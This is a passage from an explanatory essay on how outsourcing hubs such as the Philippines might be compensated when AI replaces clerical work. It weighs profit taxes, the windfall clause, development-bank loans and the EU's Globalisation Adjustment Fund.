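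Another option is to tax AI companies' profits and send part of the money to the countries that lost work. The closest existing plan is a 2021 OECD agreement to move some of the tax on the largest multinationals' profits to the countries where their customers are, but governments have not put it into effect. It would not help outsourcing countries much. If AI replaces a clerk in Manila who worked for an American insurer, the insurer is the AI company's customer, so the United States would collect the tax. Governments would need a new rule that gives a share to the countries where the work used to be done, and the US would have to agree to pay it.

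A deeper problem is that a tax on AI suppliers' profits would replace little of the hub's lost income. In the claims example, the AI supplier receives $100 for every 100 hours of work. If half of that were profit, a 20% tax would raise $10, while the hub would have lost $960 in export income. Most of the gain goes to the client, which saves $860 and may keep it as profit or pass it on to policyholders as lower premiums. The tax would raise substantial revenue only if suppliers had enough bargaining power to charge much more.

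In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits. Companies might agree because they would pay only if they became enormously rich. But hub workers could lose their jobs long before profits reached that level, and competition could keep profits modest even as AI displaced millions of clerks.

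The World Bank or the Asian Development Bank could lend hubs money for benefits and retraining, or for roads and power that would attract other industries, without any new tax rules. But the loans would have to be repaid, and a country that had just lost export income would be borrowing to cover losses that others had profited from. Grants would avoid that, but rich countries would have to finance them from the same budgets that help people much poorer than outsourcing workers, who tend to be better off than most of their neighbours.

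The European Union comes closest to a working model for helping displaced workers across borders. Its Globalisation Adjustment Fund helps member states support workers after large layoffs, and since 2021 it has covered layoffs caused by automation as well as trade. German taxpayers therefore help retrain workers in Spain, through a common budget that elected politicians from both countries approve. The United States and the Philippines share no such budget.

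A fund that paid out after layoffs would also miss countries at risk of a white-collar bypass, where AI does the office work before those jobs reach the country. These countries would have no clerical layoffs to report, so they would need to qualify for money to build new industries in some other way, such as by having few office jobs for their level of education.
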